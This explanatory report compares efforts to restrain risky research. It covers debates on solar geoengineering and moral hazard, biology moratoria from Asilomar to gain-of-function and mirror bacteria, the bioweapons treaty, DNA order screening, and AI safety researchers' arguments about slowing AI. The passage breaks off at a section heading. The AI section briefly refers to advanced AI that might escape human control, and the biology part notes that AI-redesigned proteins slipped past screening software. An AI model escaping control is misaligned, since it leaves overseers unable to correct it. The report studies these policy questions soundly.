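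The field has also paid some attention to coordination. Lawrence says research on politics, ethics and public opinion has accompanied the technical work since the first large programmes, which he considers unusual for a new technology. Sanborn and Sapinski's records suggest such research is a small part of the total. Two thirds of the research grants they found paid for modelling the effects on the climate and other natural cycles, and only government agencies paid for research on governance and ethics.

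### The moral hazard argument, premise by premise

The fear behind the backlash is known as *moral hazard*, a term from insurance. A homeowner insured against fire has less reason to prevent one, because the insurer bears most of the loss. The legal scholar Albert Lin applied the idea to geoengineering in 2013. He treated the government that funds research as the insurer and the public as the insured. The argument counts against research only if research makes people expect that cooling will be available, this expectation weakens emissions cuts, and the resulting harm outweighs the benefits of the research.

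The first premise is doubtful for the general public, most of whom have not heard of the technology, but more plausible for investors and officials. In a 2010 talk, Bill Gates called solar geoengineering "an insurance policy" that could buy 20 or 30 years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that the world would need far more energy than people had thought, and that he "unfortunately" expected something like geoengineering to be used as a stopgap. Neither remark shows that the speaker would otherwise have supported faster cuts.

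The direction of the effect in the second premise is uncertain. Learning that serious scientists are considering spraying sulphur into the sky might reassure people or alarm them. An expert group convened to plan research concluded in *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) that the relationship was too complex to say whether encouraging the research would discourage emissions cuts.

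People who make the argument often leave out the third premise, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters. Let the harm from climate change without any research be 100. Suppose that research has a probability p of producing a technology that halves the harm, and that weaker emissions cuts raise the harm by a fraction m whether or not the technology works. The expected harm is then

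100 × (1 + m) × (1 − p/2).

Research makes things worse if expected harm exceeds 100. If the fix has a 50% chance of working (p = 0.5), harm would have to rise by more than a third (m > 1/3), which would require emissions cuts to weaken a great deal. If p is 0.1, an increase of just over 5% is enough. The argument against research is therefore strongest when the fix will probably fail but people believe in it anyway. Side effects and the risk of termination shock would lower both thresholds.

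### What happens when people hear about it

Most tests concern the second premise. Researchers tell some people about solar geoengineering and observe whether those people do less about emissions than people told about something else.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran one of the more careful experiments, with 2,284 Americans in March 2022. Participants read three short texts on different topics and earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about them. One text varied between groups and covered solar geoengineering, emissions cuts or racism. Participants could then keep their earnings or give them to a climate charity or another cause. They could also click on petitions and state their views on a carbon tax. Nobody told them the study was about climate change, so they had less reason to give the answers the researchers might want.

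| Topic of the text (number of readers) | Gave to the climate charity | Clicked on the climate petition | Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering (910) | 15.4% | 15.3% | 3.71 |
| Emissions cuts (678) | 14.3% | 16.2% | 3.81 |
| Racism (696) | 14.8% | 15.8% | 3.80 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering readers and the others was statistically significant. The largest hint of moral hazard was in support for the carbon tax, which was 0.08 points lower among geoengineering readers than among those who read about racism, after adjusting for other characteristics (p = 0.083, against a threshold of 0.01 set in advance). Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ruled out any change in the donation rate of more than 5 percentage points.

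That limit is less strict than it sounds, because only about 15% of people gave to the climate charity. The standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of 2.7 percentage points, which would mean losing nearly one climate donor in five, to a rise of 3.9. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on the public, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* measured a far smaller commitment among far more people. Its three experiments showed advertisements for a large American environmental group to about 340,000 Facebook users. The first counted how many users "liked" the group's page after seeing an advertisement about either solar geoengineering or clean technology. In the broadest audience, 1.51% liked the page after a message presenting geoengineering as part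 of sensible policy, and 1.68% did after the clean technology version. The rate was 1.77% for a message attacking geoengineering as an excuse invented by "Big Oil" and 1.96% for one attacking Big Oil without mentioning geoengineering. Neither difference was significant.

Clicking "like" takes almost no effort, and its meaning is unclear. Merk and Wagner planned to treat extra likes for the "sensible" geoengineering message as a sign that it was displacing interest in emissions cuts, but someone who joins an environmental group after seeing such a message may well want both geoengineering and emissions cuts. Harvard's geoengineering research programme, which Wagner co-directed, partly funded the study.

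Earlier results are mixed. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe an American experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for emissions cuts, by an amount that depended on how the text described the technology. In other experiments, information about geoengineering raised support for a carbon tax in one American sample and made Germans who read it more willing to pay for emissions cuts. A British study found no effect on willingness to pay taxes. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) ran group games that varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were, and found that having geoengineering as an option generally led players to cooperate more on cutting emissions.

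Together, these tests suggest that a large moral hazard among the public is unlikely. But they mostly tested members of the public, while the earlier evidence of crowding out concerned modellers, energy companies and governments, who make plans that last for decades and don't base them on a paragraph read online. One game, by Talbot Andrews and colleagues, gave some players the role of policymaker. The "citizens" showed no moral hazard, but the "policymakers" somewhat expected them to. An official with that expectation might needlessly withhold research on geoengineering. The game does not show whether real officials would delay emissions cuts because they believed a fix was coming, as Crutzen's colleagues feared.

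### Agreements to leave the fix alone

Some opponents of solar geoengineering now want countries to coordinate to stop it. Academics proposed an international non-use agreement in 2022, and several governments have taken up the idea. Sanborn and Sapinski report that Vanuatu and much of Africa have resolved to oppose solar geoengineering. African governments opened talks on such an agreement in December 2025, alongside the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)* (2025). The agreement would ban public funding, outdoor experiments, patents and official promotion. No country submitted a formal resolution to the assembly itself.

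A ban on funding and experiments goes further than a ban on use. Its supporters want this because they think the damage begins with the research. But the ban would also prevent countries from learning whether a neighbour's injections were likely to harm their rainfall, which they would want to know if the neighbour went ahead anyway. Rich countries have supplied more than 99% of the research money and received 97% of it, so poorer countries currently depend on foreign researchers for most of this knowledge.

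Governments and citizens may disagree about solar geoengineering. Peace Magazine's *How People View Geoengineering* reports an international survey in which people in poorer countries worried more about moral hazard than people in rich ones, but still supported developing the technologies because they saw the climate threat as worse. According to the same article, Mexico's government blocked an experiment because the researchers had not asked permission. Researchers could meet that objection by getting consent, without giving up the research.

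### When avoiding a fix is neglect

Critics of technical fixes rarely ask whether a community can harm people by refusing to study one. Ken Caldeira and David Keith argue in *The Need for Climate Engineering Research* (Issues in Science and Technology) that a climate emergency is possible and that geoengineering could be the only affordable option that acts fast enough. Emissions cuts take decades to slow warming, while the cooling from Pinatubo's eruption began within about half a year. But Crutzen estimated in 2006 that geoengineering would need 20 years of intensive international research before anyone could use it. The world spent only about $4 million a year on that research in the early 2010s, so a government facing an emergency today would have much less knowledge to rely on than Crutzen had hoped for.

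One argument against more research is that it can't provide what an emergency would require. Sanborn and Sapinski argue that no experiment smaller than full deployment could give complete answers, and that outdoor tests can help build political support for going further. MacCracken thought research would be prudent, but noted that the United States was spending only about $3 billion a year on energy technology research, or 3 cents per citizen per day, and so was far from exhausting its better options.

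Before 2006, the avoidance probably was neglect in the sense used here. A few computer models would have cost very little, and the first people to study an option usually learn the most. The objectors relied on an untested prediction about how the public would react, which later experiments have mostly failed to support. There is also little sign that the taboo protected emissions cuts. Emissions rose while it held, and in 2025 they were more than 25% higher than in 2006, when Crutzen's essay appeared. They might have risen even faster if scientists had promoted a fix in the 1980s, but anyone who defends the taboo on those grounds has to explain why it achieved so little.

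The field's funding has grown elevenfold in a decade, which makes it harder to say whether the field is still neglected. Crutzen and Lawrence concluded in 2017 that the verdict on breaking the taboo was "still out". The larger gap may now be in coordinating how solar geoengineering is used. SRM360 describes progress towards international rules as slow, and there is still no agreed way to decide who may start the injections, who must keep them going, or how much cooling to aim for.

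## Biologists, research moratoria and the bioweapons treaty

Most climate scientists gave up little by leaving solar geoengineering alone, because few had ever worked on it. Some biologists went further in 1974, 2012, 2014 and 2024 and asked colleagues to stop experiments they were already doing or planning, with very different results. Protection against biological weapons differs because governments decide most of the spending. The United States spends thousands of times more on vaccines, drugs and other defences than all countries together spend on running the treaty that bans the weapons.

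### The recombinant DNA letter

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called *recombinant DNA*, in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had dropped a plan to do this with DNA from a tumour virus after colleagues pointed out the danger. Two years later, he discovered that other scientists were planning the same kind of experiment, and he recalls in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked".

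The US National Academy of Sciences put Berg in charge of a committee on the hazards. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment until researchers had assessed the risks. One type could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from animal tumour viruses. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique the year before. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all observed the moratorium.

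The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk, and kept only a few experiments off limits. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, when the feared accidents did not happen.

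Weinberg had expected technical fixes to provide time for social change, but at Asilomar an agreement provided time for a technical fix. The fix was weakened bacteria, which helped persuade scientists that the work could resume.

### What the Asilomar organisers left out

The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and excluded biological weapons, although many participants were worried about them. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers feared alarmist reactions and justified the decision by saying that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered the subject. This was a poor reason, because the convention had not yet come into force and provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate it, was secretly expanding its weapons programme and later used the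 new genetic techniques in it.

Susan Wright, a historian of genetic engineering, makes a broader criticism in *spineless again*, an article by the campaign group Biosafety Now. She argues that the meeting served to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary safety controls, and that Berg and his colleagues therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. The campaign site GMWatch (2025) quotes another historian, Charles Weiner, as saying that the participants had discussed "the means, not the ends".

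The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, because biologists could hope to test how well a laboratory contains bacteria but could not settle by experiment whether anyone should alter human genes. Even the safety question was hard to answer. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who remembered wondering how anyone could learn the real danger "without experimenting".

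Leaving out the public is harder to defend. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to consider them. After months of hearings, the panel reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists and let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

Biologists also had selfish reasons to restrain themselves. In her study of the conference, Katja Grace considers whether the risk of legal liability and later legislation helped shape it. Commercial interests were still small at the time. But since 1980, American universities have been able to own patents on government-funded work, and a writer in the South Seattle Emerald doubts that scientists with so much money at stake could repeat the conference.

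Some of them tried in February 2025, on the fiftieth anniversary. This time the organisers made biological weapons one of five themes. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that participants could sign statements called "entreaties". Two participants wrote in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, that with so many subjects there was no single debate like the one in 1975.

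### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Recombinant DNA proved safer than its inventors feared. A later dispute concerned *gain-of-function* research, a loose term for experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Supporters want to know which natural changes could enable an animal virus to cause a pandemic, so that health agencies can watch for those changes and prepare vaccines. Critics think the experiments could start a pandemic.

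In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in flu research. In January 2012, the two men and 37 other flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day halt to this research, which they extended to a year. They had the most to lose from a halt, but they never accepted that the research might have to end. They said from the start that it was important, and they wanted the time to explain its benefits and let governments review the rules.

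The argument resumed in 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. In July, scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. More than 300 people eventually signed. A rival group, Scientists for Science, formed within weeks. Its members, who included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do the work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease.

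Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist in the Cambridge group, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published their own estimate of the risk that year. Records from American high-containment laboratories implied about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an infection with a flu strain able to spread among people would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. The annual risk of a pandemic from one laboratory would then be between

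0.002 × 0.05 = 0.01% and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.12%.

At the lower figure, a pandemic that killed 20 million people would mean an expected 2,000 deaths for each year that a laboratory did such work. The higher figure and a deadlier virus would raise that number to more than a million.

Fouchier answered in 2015 that these records did not describe his laboratory, which had many additional precautions. He calculated that its work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Nobody can check this figure against experience. He multiplied the small chances of each precaution failing, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently, and one careless or dishonest employee can defeat several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range has a different weakness, because it applies an average accident rate to a few unusually careful laboratories.

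In October 2014, while the two sides still disagreed, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them continue. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review risky proposals. The panel received only a handful over the next few years.

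### From review to prohibition

In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, which took them more than 14 months. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces four earlier policies that relied mainly on review. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition.

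The policy bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent body reviews projects that might meet this definition. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover laboratories that take no federal money, which the government only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. It also exempts most work done purely on computers.

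The earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, but the new ones require researchers to forecast an experiment's consequences. Biologists disagree about how far the ban extends. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reactions, quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Agencies had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

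The American Society for Microbiology also objected. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research". Critics of the Cambridge group had preferred the same technical fix in 2014. By 2026 Lipsitch's side had won the argument for limits, but he doubted that officials had set them well.

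### Mirror bacteria

Biologists agreed far more quickly about *mirror bacteria*, which no one has yet made. Many of life's molecules could take either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things normally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop it, and so might the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check.

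*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in the French research agency's *CNRS Le journal*, recounts a warning about mirror bacteria that 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024. The group included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and people who had worked towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala, the first-named author, had given up a US government grant for such work. The group asked that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed the organisms would be safe. They did not ask colleagues to stop making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

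They also argued that nobody should build mirror bacteria, even with technical safeguards designed to stop the bacteria from surviving outside a laboratory. A safeguard would have to work every time, and other people could make the organism without it. Scientists at Asilomar had relied on this type of safeguard.

An earlier warning had achieved much less. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that scientists first raised the danger in 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China later funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. He reports that no group is known to be working on it now, and that experts think creating it would take another 10 to 30 years.

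After the 2024 warning, biologists discussed mirror life at the Asilomar anniversary meeting and at conferences in Paris and Manchester. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium in 2025. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. Four months later, the American ban on gain-of-function funding covered the creation of mirror organisms. The world's largest public funder of biomedical research had adopted the warning's main request within 20 months, although Huxiu notes that no government had made it law and that some scientists question a ban at this stage.

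Technical work has continued alongside the campaign. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported progress towards detecting mirror organisms. Detection could help to enforce a ban, and to respond if the ban failed.

It is harder to decide which research that could lead to a mirror cell should be restricted. Ireland reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of experts formed around the issue, has warned that progress on mirror molecules and on building ordinary cells from scratch could together make a mirror cell much easier to build. Both fields already employ many biologists and may lead to new medicines, so limiting them would mean giving up far more than promising not to build mirror cells, which nobody is doing now.

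### Billions for medicines and four posts for the treaty

Biologists also helped bring about the ban on biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, pressed the American government to give up its biological weapons, which President Nixon did in 1969. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Its parties, now numbering 189, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

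Far more money is spent on defence than on the treaty. Congress gave four US health agencies $6.7 billion for civilian *countermeasures* in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), by the US health department agency ASPR. The money paid for vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and stockpiles. The convention's Implementation Support Unit has four posts, up from three before 2022, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's annual budget at about $1.4 million. The four agencies' funding is nearly 4,800 times that estimate.

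The ratio exaggerates the contrast. The American total also covers chemical and nuclear threats and natural outbreaks, with pandemic flu as the largest single item, so the government would need much of it even if nobody ever made a biological weapon. The total would be higher, though, if it included the Pentagon's programmes. Factories and clinical trials also cost more than meetings. The agencies estimate that they need $66.9 billion over five years, twice what current budgets would supply, but they did not weigh this against other uses of the money.

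Comparing one treaty with another avoids most of these problems. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €80 million. The biological convention has no such organisation, and one of the same size would cost 1% to 2% of what the United States spends on countermeasures.

More money alone would not close that gap. The chemical inspectors can do their work because governments agreed to let them in. Governments have not given the biological support unit an inspection role, and its four officials mostly organise meetings, collect reports and help countries to join. The European Union has contributed more than €14 million since 2006, mainly for training in developing countries, according to UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*.

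### The protocol that failed in 2001

Governments did try to make the convention enforceable. From 1995 to 2001, they negotiated a protocol under which each country would declare its most relevant laboratories and factories, and an international body would visit them and investigate suspected violations. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft. American officials said that the visits would not catch cheats and would put companies' trade secrets and biodefence work at risk. At a conference that December, they proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned without agreement.

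The objection about cheating had merit. Seismologists can tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, but a biological weapons programme can use the same equipment, microbes and skills as a vaccine factory. An inspector therefore often has to judge intent. The Soviet Union had run a huge secret programme for years after it signed the convention.

Experience in Iraq supports both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers there than the protocol would have granted, and they still needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. But they did get the admission, partly by comparing the supplies Iraq had imported with what its hospitals could have used. Supporters of the protocol wanted to make cheating slower, more expensive and more likely to leave contradictions in the records; they never expected certainty.

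Biologists did work on verification. The Federation of American Scientists set up a working group on it in 1989, and the group's members gave the negotiators detailed proposals. The American drug industry opposed routine visits. Biologists lacked a funder like the Pentagon agency that had paid for research on detecting nuclear tests, so governments had to decide about inspections without a comparable body of research.

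### Talks that may end in December 2026

The parties did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Agreement has been slow because every decision requires consensus. Russia's objections to the role of observers have prevented substantive annual meetings, according to CBW Events (2025), a news service on the negotiations. In December 2025, delegations from 119 countries met for talks scheduled to last three days, but closed the meeting on the first day without adopting their rules of procedure or a programme of work. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records little else except the dates of the next sessions.

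The working group has done better. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, officials counted 93.5% of its draft report as agreed or close to it. Almost all the wording on verification was settled, but it covers only what future discussions should address, so governments that adopt it would be agreeing to keep talking about inspections. The report would also create one body to review new science and another to help countries with peaceful biology. Some governments still disagree about when a country may refuse to export biological materials, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this among the most deeply contested issues.

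The final five days of negotiations began in Geneva on 7 December. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that the treaty had no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

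Some observers think the convention works better than its critics say. Biological weapons have not become widespread in the past half-century, though many people feared they would, and CBW Events (2026) gives the convention much of the credit. But the weapons are also unpredictable and hard to use, so it is unclear how much of this restraint the convention explains. All parties agreed to submit annual reports on laboratories and outbreaks. A record 113 have done so, but about 40% have not.

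### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen and whether they have a legitimate reason. The screening software is a technical fix, but it protects the public only if suppliers use it. Screening costs money, and a company that skips it can charge less. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening and laboratory regulation as parts of a single approach to prevention.

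Suppose a share *s* of suppliers screen their orders, and their software catches a share *d* of dangerous ones. A careless buyer who places a dangerous order with a randomly chosen supplier is caught with probability *s* × *d*, which depends on both how many suppliers screen and how well their software works.

| Suppliers that screen | Dangerous orders the software catches | Chance of catching a careless buyer |
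|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 76% |
| 80% | 99% | 79% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

Better software adds three percentage points, while a rule that binds every supplier adds 19. The difference is greater against a determined buyer, who will look for a company that doesn't screen. The two kinds of work also make each other more valuable, since a universal rule would achieve nothing if the software caught nothing.

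Suppliers first coordinated voluntarily. In 2009, several large companies formed a consortium with a common screening protocol, and its members have estimated that they account for about 80% of the market. In 2024, the American government told scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, and Britain issued voluntary guidance. President Trump's order of May 2025 called for a revised American framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

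The screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening programs had missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned, and that developers had since improved the programs. The improvements protect the public only where suppliers install them, which is another reason for a common rule.

### When biologists accept limits

Biologists accepted some limits on their work and fought others, perhaps because the limits differed in how much they harmed existing careers, how visible the benefit of the restricted research was, and how many laboratories they affected.

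| Proposed limit | Cost to existing careers | Benefit of the research | Laboratories affected | Biologists' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Months of delay | Large and widely expected | Potentially many | Protests, but full compliance |
| Bird flu, 2012 | A year of delay | Disputed | A few | Compliance |
| Pandemic pathogens, 2014 | Possible end of some research programmes | Disputed | About 20 funded projects | Deep split |
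| Gain-of-function ban, 2026 | Loss of federal funding | Disputed, but includes work on common diseases | Potentially any that study pathogens | Objections, even from supporters of limits |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Close to none | Small, if mirror molecules remain available | None known | Wide agreement |

The number of laboratories affected is the weakest explanation for whether biologists accepted a moratorium. The 2014 proposal affected few laboratories but divided the field, while the 1974 moratorium applied to any biologist who wanted to use recombinant DNA, a promising new technique. The visible benefits of the research do not explain the difference either, since recombinant DNA offered the most and its inventors still stopped.

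Harm to careers fits the evidence better, provided that it takes into account how long a limit lasts. Biologists accepted delays to valuable work when they expected to resume it, and they accepted an indefinite ban on work that almost nobody was doing. They resisted when a limit threatened to end research that colleagues had built their careers on. The explanation based on credit would predict this, because a scientist can recover more easily from losing a year of work than from losing a speciality.

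Five cases are too few to separate these causes, and mirror bacteria score low on all three. The danger also differed. A flu laboratory might cause a terrible pandemic, but the 38 scientists feared that mirror bacteria could also do irreversible damage to most plants and animals, so they might have asked for a ban even if they had had to give up a lot. The list also omits experiments that scientists quietly decided not to do, as Berg did before 1974, because such decisions rarely leave a record. The dispute over which mirror molecules and synthetic cells to restrict will be a better test, because the danger is the same but some of the people who must agree would have to give up research they are already doing.

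## How AI safety researchers have argued about slowing AI

Researchers who feared that advanced AI might escape human control worked on the problem for most of two decades before many of them talked openly about slowing AI down. They mainly did *alignment research*, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Biologists, by contrast, called for a halt to the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments a year after colleagues developed the technique.

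Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, accused AI safety researchers of neglecting efforts to slow AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a December 2022 essay. She reported that people around her who worried about extinction from AI had historically "dismissed and ignored" plans to actively slow it, though many of them agreed that nobody should speed it up. In her caricature of the usual conversation, some people propose to design a perfectly good superhuman AI, admit that this is extremely ambitious, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When someone then suggests that people stop building dangerous AI, they object that this would require coordinating too many people.

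Grace objected most to researchers treating difficulties in alignment as a reason to work harder but difficulties in slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. She did not insist that slowing AI was right, and wrote that she "could go either way" on measures for the near term.

She acknowledged that her evidence was her own impression of her circle, but other people had noticed the same thing. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* appeared earlier in 2022. A year later, its author recalled that most people at the time had thought slowing AI was impossible or undesirable, for some good reasons and a lot that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb".

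### If the careful companies slow down first

Scott Alexander explained the reluctance to slow AI in August 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine that Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked the same way. People worried about AI risk had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the biggest safety teams worked for the two biggest AI developers.

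Alexander argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones "most capable of feeling shame". If they slowed down, developers who cared less about safety would take the lead. He asked whether his readers would rather get *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. He had made up the dates, and he conceded that a thirty-year delay might allow enough alignment research to change the answer.

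Grace replied that people call the situation an arms race without checking the payoffs. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a probability p that everything is destroyed, which costs each player 10. Building alone is worth

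9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p,

compared with 0 if neither builds. If the other player builds anyway, joining in costs 1 + 10p on average and staying out costs 10. Grace worked through probabilities of zero, 50% and 100%, and her numbers imply a rule for the rest:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other player does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the other player does |
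| Above 90% | Don't build, whatever the other player does |

In the middle range, both players hold back if they trust each other and build if they don't. Verification would be most useful there, because each player wants to hold back if it can be sure the other will.

The 45% threshold depends on treating extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone is worth 9 − 110p, and the threshold falls to about 8%. Grace cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% to 10%, so people who accept that estimate could be above or below the threshold.

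This model assumes that both players are equally likely to cause a disaster, whereas Alexander was worried about replacing a careful developer with a careless one. Grace addressed that in a second model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into speed. The other player's best choice is still full safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first, because half the benefit of its safety work carries over to the rival. That is a generous assumption about a careless rival. Grace called her models flawed and claimed only that it is "pretty non-obvious" whether racing helps.

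### Goodwill at the AI companies

Alexander also thought safety researchers would lose a lot by opposing the companies. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most other AI researchers felt neutral or positive about safety, and a campaign against their work might make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to restraint later. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said it might be best to pause as superintelligence got closer. Alexander found the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim, actually".

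Grace disliked that advocating a slowdown was commonly described as "defecting" against friends. She wrote that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many already thought the risk was serious. If safety researchers feared that AI companies would punish them, she argued, they should say so, because "defection" makes asking for caution sound like the wrongdoing. She also pointed out that people outside AI safety could campaign for a slowdown without betraying anyone.

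This answers the moral objection better than the practical one. Researchers who rely on an AI company for their salary and access to models may lose both if they argue for slowing AI, whatever people call it. They therefore have a reason to avoid the subject, as the funding explanation would predict.

### Whether to delay now or later

Another objection is that chips would keep improving during a halt even if nobody trained larger models. If the computing power a fixed budget buys doubled every two years, it would grow eightfold during a six-year halt, and developers could then jump straight to far more capable systems. Society would have less time to learn from the systems in between. Steady progress now might instead use the added computing power gradually.

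A related argument is that developers can delay for only so long, and should wait to do so until safety researchers have more advanced systems to study. Grace knew of no decisive analysis of either argument and thought they "could basically all go either way". But she argued that time is valuable because research continues, relations between governments change, and public opinion can shift quickly.

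A halt to AI development that also limits chips would reduce the build-up of computing power during the halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, proposed a ceiling on the computing power used to train any AI system. The ceiling would fall as algorithms became more efficient.

The argument for slowing AI later is a poor reason to ignore agreements now. Governments took decades to negotiate a comprehensive nuclear test ban, so anyone who wants the option of suddenly halting AI development has to prepare well in advance.

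### Rivalry with China

Alexander thought the biggest problem with regulation was that American rules don't bind Chinese developers. He extended his question about dates to include a Chinese superintelligence in 2048. He wrote that an agreement with China was "not technically prevented by the laws of physics" but sounded really hard. When he raised this with people who work on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment. "Okay, fine, you win this one", he wrote. The concession supports Grace's complaint that researchers judged the two kinds of work by different standards.

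Grace argued that a government that expects advanced AI to kill its citizens has no reason to build it first. If the United States would slow down were it not for China, China could propose that both countries slow down. Countries with different cultures have also ended up with similar limits on other technologies without negotiating them. Very few scientists anywhere have tried to clone people or edit human embryos for reproduction, and China imprisoned one who used gene editing on babies.

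The nuclear test ban is a closer comparison for slowing AI than human cloning, because cloning gives an army no advantage within a generation. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, yet they agreed to stop the tests that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. Whether the United States and China could reach a similar agreement on AI depends partly on what inspectors could detect, which technical researchers are well placed to study.

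### Does slowing AI have any chance?

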